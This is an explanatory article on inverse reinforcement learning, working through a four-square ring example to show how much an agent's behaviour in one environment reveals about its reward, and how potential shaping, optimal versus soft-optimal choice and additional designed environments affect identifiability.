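# Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour in a single environment

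## The observer, the agent and the single environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer specifies the reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who watches expert pilots fly a helicopter. Each of them has a log of situations and decisions that does not include the reward.

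Often the whole log also comes from one setting, such as one labour market, one hospital's rules or one tax regime. The observer then sees only how the agent behaves under those conditions, and has to judge how much that behaviour can reveal about the reward.

### Origins

This question was studied before it had its current name. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, the rule by which a machine sets its inputs from its current state. He asked for all the performance measures under which that law would be optimal, of which there is usually more than one. He gave a complete answer for a narrow class of systems, those with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and a single control variable.

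Economists had a parallel tradition, revealed preference, which infers people's preferences from their choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to this tradition. The early economic work dealt with choices that have immediate outcomes. By the late 1970s, economists had moved on to decisions that play out over time, such as how many workers a firm employs from one period to the next (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021). This work grew into the field of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the field's history and methods with those of IRL.

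Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The central difficulty, which they state in the abstract, is that many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the idea to train a learner from an expert's demonstrations.

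### Environment, reward and policy

An environment has four parts. Its states are the situations the agent can be in, and its actions are the things the agent can do. Its transition probabilities, written T(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Its discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one.

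The reward function is separate from the environment. It gives the number r(s, a) that the agent receives for taking action a in state s, or r(s) if the reward depends only on the state. The environment and reward function together form a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The policy completely describes the agent's behaviour in the environment, and a trajectory is a sample of that behaviour.

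To choose well the agent has to look past the next reward. The long-run value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there onwards:

V(s) = expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

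An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q. This makes it a poor subject for study, because its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. It typically uses one action per state, as Cao and colleagues point out, and its choice does not shift smoothly when the reward changes.

A soft-optimal agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-run value:

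π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ), summed over all available actions a′.

λ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the agent becomes optimal, and as it grows, the agent's choices become closer to random. The formula follows from a modified goal, in which the agent receives at every step its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choice. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. The long-run value, including the entropy bonus, is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Every action keeps some positive probability, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged.

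Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would care about the entropy of their own choices. Economists reach the same formula by assuming that the agent always picks its best action, but that a random shock only the agent can see raises or lowers the appeal of each action at each step. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the same reward yields the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories under both accounts. An observer therefore cannot tell the two accounts apart from a log of states and actions, however long it is.

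A last definition concerns the observer. A feature is a measurable property of a state or action on which the observer allows the reward to depend, and a weight is the amount of reward per unit of that feature. With features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the reward becomes

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …,

and the observer has only the weights to find. Abbeel and Ng had driving in mind, a task in which people can list what matters far more easily than they can write down how to trade one item against another. The list is the observer's choice, and the agent has no part in it.

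### Four squares in a ring

A simple example environment has four squares in a ring, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise. Each turn, the agent must step to one of the two neighbouring squares, and steps never fail. It receives reward 1 for each turn it begins on square 3 and 0 for every other turn. It discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per turn and is soft-optimal at temperature 1.

Squares 1 and 3 have the same neighbours, squares 2 and 4. Whatever the agent can reach from square 1 it can reach equally well from square 3, so the long-run values of these two squares differ by exactly the difference in their rewards: V(3) − V(1) = 1. Now put the agent on square 2. Stepping to square 3 is worth 0.9 × V(3) and stepping to square 1 is worth 0.9 × V(1), a gap of 0.9. The soft-optimal formula turns that gap into a probability of

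1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71

for the step to square 3. The same holds on square 4. Squares 2 and 4 mirror each other and have equal value, so from squares 1 and 3 the agent goes either way with equal chance.

| Square | Reward | Long-run value | Chance of stepping clockwise | Chance of stepping anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.53 | 0.50 (to 2) | 0.50 (to 4) |
| 2 | 0 | 9.82 | 0.71 (to 3) | 0.29 (to 1) |
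| 3 | 1 | 10.53 | 0.50 (to 4) | 0.50 (to 2) |
| 4 | 0 | 9.82 | 0.29 (to 1) | 0.71 (to 3) |

The values look large for an agent that can earn at most 1 per turn because they include the entropy bonus. Of the 9.53 on square 1, about 3.03 is discounted reward and 6.50 is bonus. On the economists' account, that 6.50 is real payoff that the agent gets from the private shocks, which the observer never sees.

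At a temperature of 0.1, the agent on square 2 would step to square 3 more than 99.9 percent of the time, but at a temperature of 10 it would do so only about 52 percent of the time.

### From a record to a reward

Suppose the observer knows the ring and has a log of the agent's steps. To get from the log to the reward, the observer must make two inferences and one assumption, each of which can be wrong independently of the others.

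The observer has to estimate the policy from the log. The obvious method is to count how often the agent made each move from each square, such as the share of its visits to square 2 after which it stepped to square 3. Cao and colleagues note that such shares converge on the true policy if the agent keeps returning to every state. A soft-optimal agent does so whenever every state is reachable from every other, but an optimal agent may not. In the ring, an optimal agent that starts on square 2 goes to square 3, has to leave, and comes straight back, so it never visits square 1 and the log doesn't show what it would do there. Even with a soft-optimal agent, shares from a short log differ from 0.71 by chance, but this sampling error shrinks with more data.

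The observer must then infer the reward from the policy, and more data does not help with this step. Even if the observer knew every probability in the table exactly, many reward functions would fit it. Cao and colleagues count one free number for every state. The set of all rewards that fit is called the consistent set. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) already treated the two problems separately. Two of its algorithms take the whole policy as known, and the third works from a finite set of trajectories.

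The assumption is a model of choice, which specifies how the agent's policy depends on its reward. Without one, the observer can infer nothing about the reward from behaviour. Most IRL algorithms assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality or causal entropy maximisation, according to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). The soft-optimal agent described above follows the causal entropy maximisation model. Boltzmann rationality uses the same exponential formula but computes each action's value as though the agent would act optimally from the next step on.

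The reward the observer infers depends on how they assume the agent chooses. In the ring, suppose the observer knows the 71 percent for certain and takes the reward to depend on the square alone. If they assume temperature 1, the reward at square 3 must be 1 higher than at square 1, and if they assume temperature 2, it must be 2 higher. If they assume the agent is optimal, the two squares must have the same reward even though the agent favours square 3, because an optimal agent mixes only between actions of equal value.

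### Copying, predicting and knowing

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the observer wants. The least demanding aim is to imitate the agent in the environment where it was seen, which requires knowing the agent's policy but not the reasons for it. A machine that steps to square 3 with probability 0.71 from squares 2 and 4, and tosses a coin on squares 1 and 3, copies the agent perfectly. An imitator may still use an inferred reward, which need not be accurate. Abbeel and Ng show that their learner performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

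Predicting the agent's behaviour in a different environment is harder. Cao and colleagues explain why using the Lucas critique, an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists at the time forecast the effect of a new government measure from models that summarised how people had behaved. Lucas objected that people's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so when the government changes those circumstances, the rules change too and the old summary is no longer a reliable guide. The goal behind the rules may stay the same, and in IRL that goal is represented by the reward.

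Suppose the ring changes slightly, so that one step in ten carries the agent the opposite way from the one it chose. The choice on square 2 now makes less difference to where the agent lands, so the gap in value falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the agent chooses square 3 with probability 0.67. The copy still chooses it with probability 0.71, but an observer who has the reward can recompute the policy and get 0.67. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the general point that a change in the noise of the transitions is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still transfers.

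That is true of the agent's actual reward, but less safe to assume of a reward that merely fits its behaviour. Suppose a second agent is identical to the first except that it also receives 5 on squares 2 and 4. In the original ring the two agents have the same policy, because squares 1 and 3 still differ by 1, squares 2 and 4 are still equal, and an agent that must move every turn alternates between the two pairs whatever it prefers. The two agents can't be told apart in the slippery ring either. If they can also stand still, however, their behaviour differs. On square 2 the first agent stays put about 23 percent of the time and heads for square 3 about 62 percent of the time, while the second stays put about 94 percent of the time. An observer who had watched only the original ring could have picked either reward, and the wrong one would have led to very inaccurate predictions of this behaviour.

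Economists make predictions of this kind, sometimes from behaviour under a single policy. Rawat and Rust describe the case of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has varied it little, so there is little data on what Danes do when the tax is lower. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. These simulated results are only as reliable as the assumptions used to choose one set of preferences from all those compatible with the data.

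The most demanding aim is to know the reward for its own sake. The health economist wants to learn how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and a policy analyst may want to say who gains from a reform, which requires knowing people's preferences as well as forecasting their behaviour. Skalse and Abate note that inferred preferences that differ from the demonstrator's real ones can be good enough for imitating the demonstrator, but not for understanding it. They are sometimes good enough for forecasting too. Someone who only needs to predict behaviour on the slippery ring can use either of the two rewards above and always be right. But the two rewards have opposite implications for whether the agent likes being on squares 2 and 4, and watching the original ring for longer can't show which is correct.

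## What unlimited data from one environment leaves open

Suppose an observer has unlimited data and so knows the exact probability of every action in every state. The observer also knows the environment and whether the agent is optimal or soft-optimal, including the temperature if it is soft-optimal, but doesn't know the reward. How narrowly the policy constrains the reward depends on the type of agent.

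### Optimal agents

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Their condition covers rewards that depend only on the state, and Oh derives it in a set of lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An optimal agent compares its actions by long-run value, and the reward in the current state doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for every action. The action the agent takes must therefore lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those from any other action.

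Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition for all states at once:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a.

R is the list of unknown rewards, one per state. P_π is a table whose row for state s gives the chance of each next state when the agent follows the observed policy, and P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists each state's long-run value under the observed policy, which is the reward now plus the expected rewards at all later steps, discounted by γ per step. Multiplying this list by P_π − P_a gives what the agent would lose in each state by taking action a once and then returning to its policy, apart from a factor of γ. These losses must all be zero or positive.

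The observer knows everything in the formula except R, so each line is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. If the observer also sets a lowest and a highest possible reward, the consistent set is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Any average of two rewards in the set is also in the set. The all-zero reward is in the set whatever the agent did, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. Under that reward, no action is better than any other, so all behaviour is optimal.

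In the ring, an optimal agent on square 2 or square 4 steps to square 3. On squares 1 and 3 both directions are equally good, so suppose that it always steps to square 2. With r₁ for the reward on square 1 and so on, the inequalities reduce to two:

r₃ ≥ r₁ and r₂ ≥ r₄.

If every reward has to lie between −1 and 1, these two conditions rule out three quarters of the possibilities by volume. The remaining quarter includes the true reward, which is (0, 0, 1, 0) in the order of the squares, as well as (−1, 1, 1, −1) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5). The observer learns which square of each pair is at least as good as the other, but not by how much. The agent would act the same way whether square 3 were better than square 1 by 1 or by 0.001.

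### Picking one reward from the set

An algorithm has to return one reward, so Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among the consistent ones. The rule scores each reward by adding up, over all states, the gap in value between the agent's action and the best alternative, then subtracting a penalty proportional to the reward's total size across states. It chooses the reward with the highest score. The gaps favour rewards that make the agent's actions clearly the best, on the idea that such rewards explain those actions more strongly. The penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states.

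Every reward in the set fits the policy perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer large gaps over small ones, or zeros over other numbers. Amin and Singh call the rule a heuristic. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, describes such rules as secondary objectives that researchers impose to get a unique answer, and notes that different studies impose different ones.

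In the ring, the rule's answer depends on the limits on rewards, the size of the penalty, and how the agent breaks ties. The gaps add up to 2(r₃ − r₁) + 2(r₂ − r₄). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is less than 2 per unit of reward, the rule pushes every reward to its limit and returns (−1, 1, 1, −1). If the penalty is more than 2, it returns all zeros. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a small penalty gives (0, 1, 1, 0). All three answers are wrong. If the agent instead breaks its ties by stepping clockwise from both square 1 and square 3, it does just as well, but the second inequality becomes r₂ = r₄. With the same limits of 0 and 1 and a small penalty, the rule then returns the true reward exactly.

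Amin and Singh tested the rule in simulation. They put an optimal agent on a ten-by-ten grid with reward 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest, and gave the rule the agent's complete policy. They tried 100 random layouts of walls and ten penalty sizes, ran each combination 20 times, and scored each combination by its largest error on any square. The best combination still had an error above 5. Guessing 5 for every square, without watching the agent, would have given a largest error of 5. The measure is strict, since one badly judged square determines the score, but more data from the same layout would not have helped.

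### Soft-optimal agents

A soft-optimal agent's policy also reflects how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues prove exactly how far this information goes. Take any policy that gives every action some positive probability, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then makes the policy soft-optimal and gives the states the long-run values v:

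r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

The first term comes from the agent's behaviour. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so this term lowers the reward for each action, and lowers it more for actions the agent takes less often. The other two terms depend on v, which the observer is free to choose.

One half of the proof shows that every consistent reward has the form given above. A soft-optimal agent takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), so Q(s, a) equals V(s) + λ log π(a | s). Q(s, a) also equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives this form, with the agent's real values V in place of v.

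The other half shows that any v will do. Build a reward from an arbitrary v, and let V be the values that a soft-optimal agent would really have under it. Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the mismatch between them. The equation for V then becomes

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) g(s′)), with the outer sum over actions.

The right-hand side is an average of terms no greater than exp(γ × the largest g). At the state where g is largest, g is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, it can't be positive. By the same argument, the smallest g can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the choice formula gives back the observed policy.

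Cao and colleagues also give a quick count of what remains free. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. In the ring, a reward that may depend on both square and step has 8 numbers, and the policy has 4 independent ones, so 4 remain free.

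The table gives three of the infinitely many rewards that produce the ring agent's policy exactly.

| Square | Step | True reward | Reward with v = 0 everywhere | Reward with clockwise steps set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clockwise, to 2 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | anticlockwise, to 4 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.45 |
| 2 | clockwise, to 3 | 0 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 2 | anticlockwise, to 1 | 0 | −1.24 | −0.50 |
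| 3 | clockwise, to 4 | 1 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | anticlockwise, to 2 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.45 |
| 4 | clockwise, to 1 | 0 | −1.24 | 0 |
| 4 | anticlockwise, to 3 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.50 |

With v = 0, every square has the same long-run value, so the agent is indifferent to where it ends up. It tends to step to square 3 only because that step has a higher immediate reward than the alternative. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods based on maximum entropy implicitly set v = 0, and so treat the agent as short-sighted.

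The last column follows a convention from economics. Kang explains that economists often pick one "anchor" action in each state and declare its reward known. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, with a cost specified in advance. The policy leaves one number per state undetermined, and the anchor supplies it, so the rest of the reward follows. Kang calls this a normalization because, whatever policy the agent has, some reward with the declared anchor values will fit it, so the data can't show that those values are wrong. In the ring, setting the reward for every clockwise step to 0 contradicts the true reward, which is 1 for the clockwise step from square 3. The resulting reward still fits perfectly, but it makes the agent look as though it likes or dislikes stepping anticlockwise depending on where it is.

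### Potential shaping

The three rewards in the table differ from one another by potential shaping, which means adding v(s) to the reward in each state and subtracting the discounted expected v of the next state. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged because these terms cancel from one step to the next. When the agent moves to state s′, shaping subtracts γv(s′) from its reward. On the next step it adds v(s′), which is γv(s′) after discounting. Over a whole trajectory only v of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot affect that. According to Kang, two rewards give a soft-optimal agent the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping, a result that the economists Magnac and Thesmar had established for dynamic discrete choice by 2002.

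Researchers in reinforcement learning already used shaping to help agents learn faster without changing what they learn. Ng and co-authors showed in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. For optimal agents, however, shaping accounts for only part of the ambiguity, as Cao and colleagues note. Multiplying the reward by 10 in the ring, for example, is not shaping, but it also leaves an optimal agent's policy unchanged.

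### Rewards that depend only on the square

The observer may have reason to think that the agent cares only about where it is, and not about which step it takes. In the ring this cuts the reward from 8 numbers to 4. For a soft-optimal agent, the theorem then restricts v as well, because the formula has to give the same reward for both steps out of a square. Setting the two expressions equal for square 2 gives

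log(0.71/0.29) = 0.9 × (v(3) − v(1)).

The left side is 0.9, so v(3) − v(1) = 1, which means r₃ − r₁ = 1. Square 4 gives the same equation. At squares 1 and 3 the agent goes either way equally often, so v(2) = v(4), which means r₂ = r₄.

The 4 independent probabilities in the policy therefore determine only two numbers, r₃ − r₁ and r₄ − r₂. The other two probabilities can be used to check the assumption that reward depends on the square alone. If the agent stepped to square 3 with probability 0.71 from square 2 but 0.60 from square 4, no such reward could explain it. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a reward depending only on the state exists only if a single v solves the equations for all states at once, and for an arbitrary policy there is usually no such v.

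The data leave two numbers undetermined. One is a constant added to the reward on all four squares. The other is a bonus on both even squares, such as the 5 that the second agent received in the earlier example. This bonus doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the agent lands on an even square every other turn whatever it does. Shaping with a v of about 26.3 on the even squares and 23.7 on the odd ones adds 5 to the reward on squares 2 and 4 and nothing on squares 1 and 3.

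Cao and colleagues show when an environment has a hidden direction like this one. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If actions never fail, a state-only reward is identified up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. In the ring, squares 1 and 3 are linked through square 2, and squares 2 and 4 through square 1, but no chain joins an odd square to an even one. Chains would connect all the squares in a ring of five, or in a ring of four where the agent could stand still. With random transitions, the same test works if the agent has, in each state, as many sufficiently different actions as there are states it could land in.

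An optimal agent's behaviour tells us even less about its reward. Its policy reveals at most the signs of r₃ − r₁ and r₄ − r₂, while a soft-optimal agent's policy also reveals their sizes.

### Units and real differences

Some of this freedom, which Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability, concerns only how the observer writes the reward down. Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment with those states. They compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents. To remove it, they subtract the lowest reward and divide by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

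They put the all-zero reward in the same category. No experiment can rule it out, because an agent with that reward is indifferent to every outcome and could behave in any way, including the way it did. They therefore count a method as successful if it finds the reward of every agent that isn't indifferent, whatever it returns for agents that are indifferent.

The remaining ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in some other environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward on another square, y, and so pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. Both rewards fit the agent's policy in that maze, but they could lead to different behaviour in a maze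 with different walls.

In the ring, the true reward (0, 0, 1, 0) is already in Amin and Singh's standard form. Adding 5 to the even squares gives (0, 5, 1, 5), whose standard form is (0, 1, 0.2, 1). The two forms differ, so the bonus on even squares changes what the agent is rewarded for, while adding a constant to every square changes only the notation. The scale also matters for a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature, because doubling the reward would raise its chance of stepping from square 2 to square 3 (from 0.71 to 0.86).

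Representational ambiguity does not affect predictions of choices, but it matters to an analyst who wants to compare gains between people. Two people's choices may show that each prefers one job to another, but if the unit of reward is arbitrary, those choices do not show who would gain more from switching.

### How the agent and the data change the ambiguity

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) set out what remains undetermined about the reward for several types of agent and data. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which adds another kind of ambiguity that they call S′-redistribution. The agent chooses its action before it knows where it will land, so only the average reward over the possible next states affects its choice. Raising the reward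 for one next state and lowering it for another therefore doesn't change the policy if the average stays the same.

| What the observer knows | What stays free |
|---|---|
| Policy of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Trajectories of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping, redistribution over next states, and all rewards in places out of reach from the start |
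| Policy of an optimal agent that uses all its best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state |
| Trajectories of an optimal agent that uses all its best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state the agent visits |

One formula connects these cases, if the reward is averaged over next states. Every consistent reward has the form

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − d(s, a),

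where d(s, a) is the amount by which action a falls short. For a soft-optimal agent, d(s, a) is −λ log π(a | s), which the observer can calculate from the policy. For an optimal agent, the observer knows only that d is zero for the best actions and positive for the others. An optimal agent thus leaves one free number per state, as a soft-optimal agent does, and also leaves the size of every shortfall open.

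Trajectories can contain less information than the full policy because the agent may not go everywhere. With a soft-optimal agent, the only places missing from the data are those it could not have reached from where it started. An optimal agent also avoids some places it could reach. Rewards there are almost unconstrained, except that they can't be high enough to make going there the better choice. When an optimal agent starts on square 2 of the ring and stays away from square 1, the observer can infer only that square 1 is no better than square 3.

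Other kinds of data can narrow down the reward further. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares pairs of short stretches of behaviour and makes mistakes more often when the two are close in total reward. If the stretches can be as short as a single step, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The person can then compare immediate rewards directly, whereas an agent's choices always depend on later rewards as well.

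### Whether the ambiguity matters

The observer can pick any of the consistent rewards for a soft-optimal agent in the environment where they watched it, because all of them lead to the same behaviour there. The results of Skalse and colleagues support the stronger claim that computing the best possible policy in that environment gives the same answer with any of these rewards. In the ring, all three rewards in the earlier table make square 3 the best place to go from squares 2 and 4.

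The argument is weaker for an optimal agent. The inequalities of Ng and Russell guarantee only that the observed policy is one of possibly many optimal policies under each consistent reward. Under the all-zero reward every policy is optimal, so a machine given this reward may do anything. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent uses all its optimal actions. The all-zero reward then fits only an agent that uses every action in every state. Without this assumption, a consistent reward may not reproduce the behaviour even in the same environment.

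Recent work in robotics uses a more limited form of the argument. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) train robots on demonstrations and then recover the long-run value of each action, up to an unknown offset in each state. They use the result to compare actions within one state, where the offset cancels. They warn that an arbitrary offset can change the best policy if someone treats the recovered values as a reward over many steps. In the ring, for example, adding 2 to the reward for both steps out of square 1 does not favour either step over the other. But it makes square 1 worth visiting, so the chance that the agent steps from square 2 to square 3 falls from 0.71 to 0.29. Potential shaping does not have this effect, because it reduces the reward for entering square 1 by enough to cancel what it adds for leaving.

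Once the environment changes, the choice among consistent rewards can matter even for a soft-optimal agent. In the slippery ring, one step in ten goes the wrong way, and the agent steps towards square 3 from square 2 with probability 0.67. An observer who had settled on the reward with v = 0, and who attaches it to the step the agent chooses, would predict 0.71. Under that reward every square has a long-run value of 0 however the steps turn out, so the agent would never adjust to the slipping. The reward fits the old behaviour perfectly, but it predicts no better than a copy of the old policy. The shaping that separates it from the true reward used the old transition probabilities, and under the new ones the amounts it adds and subtracts no longer cancel.

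Rewards that depend on the landing square can be wrong by any amount. In the original ring, an agent that steps clockwise from square 2 never lands on square 1, so the observer can assign any reward to that event. If the observer assigns it 10, the clockwise step looks better by 1 in the slippery ring, where the event happens one time in ten, and its predicted probability rises to 0.85. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for every state and action, a reward that fits perfectly in the old environment can make any policy look optimal in the new one. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the landing state.

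The choice of reward can also matter in the same environment, if someone has to decide on the agent's behalf. Suppose a helper can place the agent on any square of the original ring before it starts. Under the true reward, the best place is square 3, with a long-run value of 10.53, compared with 9.82 for the even squares. If the reward on each even square is 5 higher, squares 2 and 4 are best, with a value of 36.13, compared with 34.21 for square 3. The helper cannot tell from the agent's steps which of the two rewards it has.

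## What a second environment adds

The helper could find out whether the agent's reward is (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 5, 1, 5) by changing the ring so that the agent may also stand still, then seeing where it stops. An optimal agent with the first reward would walk to square 3 and stay there. With the second reward, it would leave square 3 for square 2 or 4 and stay there. A longer log from the original ring would only improve the estimates of probabilities that are the same under both rewards.

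A soft-optimal agent reveals more. With the first reward, its chances of stepping from square 2 to square 3 (0.616) and of staying put (0.233) give

V(3) − V(2) = log(0.616/0.233)/0.9 ≈ 1.08.

About 0.08 of this gap arises because square 3 has slightly better squares within reach, including itself. The remaining 1.00 is the difference in reward. The same calculation shows that squares 1, 2 and 4 have equal rewards. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the square can therefore use the new ring to work out every square's reward, up to an added constant.

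If the agent is optimal, many rewards still fit its behaviour in the new ring. An agent with reward (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) would also walk to square 3 and stay. The behaviour shows which square is best, but the observer has to offer the agent a different kind of choice to learn how much better it is.

### Environments built to order

Amin and Singh designed a method for choosing environments when the observer can set the transition probabilities freely and sees an optimal agent's full policy in each one. The method has two stages, and both use only two actions.

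The first stage finds the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. The observer can test all the pairs at once in one environment, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.

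In the second stage, the agent can never leave the best or worst state. In every other state, it can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent gambles, its current state is worth no more than the gamble. The observer adjusts α separately for each state, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

Suppose the ring agent's reward is (0, 5, 1, 5). Two environments are enough to show that square 2 is among the best and square 1 is the worst. On the standard scale from 0 to 1, square 3 is worth 0.2. From square 3, the agent accepts a one-in-two chance of reaching square 2, and then a one-in-four chance, but refuses a one-in-eight chance. Its reward on square 3 must therefore be between 0.125 and 0.25, and further tests narrow the range.

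The number of environments needed grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error the observer will accept on the 0-to-1 scale. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough (seven for the best state, seven for the worst and seven for the gambles). With a million states and the same error, about 47 are enough.

### Choosing among mazes

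Amin and Singh concede that no realistic observer can reshape an environment this freely, so they also study an observer who has to pick from a fixed collection of environments. For each candidate environment, their greedy algorithm takes the least informative behaviour the agent could show there, which is the behaviour that would shrink the volume of the consistent set of rewards the least. It then picks the environment where this minimum reduction is largest.

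The greedy algorithm considers only the next environment, but this does little harm, because an environment never rules out more rewards later in the sequence than it would have earlier. Suppose the best strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume with n environments. Amin and Singh prove that the algorithm comes within ε of that volume after at most n × ln(V/ε) environments, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume.

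Amin and Singh tested the algorithm on the ten-by-ten grids described earlier, with rewards of 10, 1 and 0. The observer could add or remove walls but could not, for instance, make a step carry the agent across the grid. They compared three ways of choosing the next maze. The first placed each wall with probability one half. The second also placed half the walls on average, but varied the density of walls by row and column, which produced a wider range of mazes. The third, the greedy algorithm, drew ten mazes using the second method and chose the most informative, using 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate the volumes. After each round, all three used a version of Ng and Russell's rule to pick one reward that fitted the agent's behaviour in every maze so far.

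| Choice of mazes | Number of mazes | Largest error on any square |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy algorithm | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy algorithm | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is still serious here, because it nearly equals the difference between a square worth 1 and a square worth nothing. With an error of 0.27, the observer can tell the two apart. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, which Amin and Singh think may be because typical random mazes contained no further information. These figures come from 20 simulations with a perfectly optimal agent whose whole policy was visible in every maze.

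### Tasks with a known reward

An observer can also learn by adding rewards of known size. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that acts for a person across many tasks. In each task, the total reward is the sum of a part the machine knows, such as credit for parking a car, and a part that only the person knows and that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers.

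If the machine can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden part of the person's reward by binary search. In one design, the person can either stay in the current state or move to a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. The machine adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and sees whether the person stays. If all hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight demonstrations narrow each of them to a range of less than 0.01, however many states there are. The known rewards also fix the scale of an optimal agent's reward, which would otherwise be ambiguous.

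This works because the person can choose to stay. In the original ring, the agent has to alternate between odd and even squares, so no set of bonuses on the squares would reveal the 5 on squares 2 and 4. Bonuses could still reveal the size of r₃ − r₁, because an optimal agent would switch from square 3 to square 1 once a growing bonus on square 1 passed 1.

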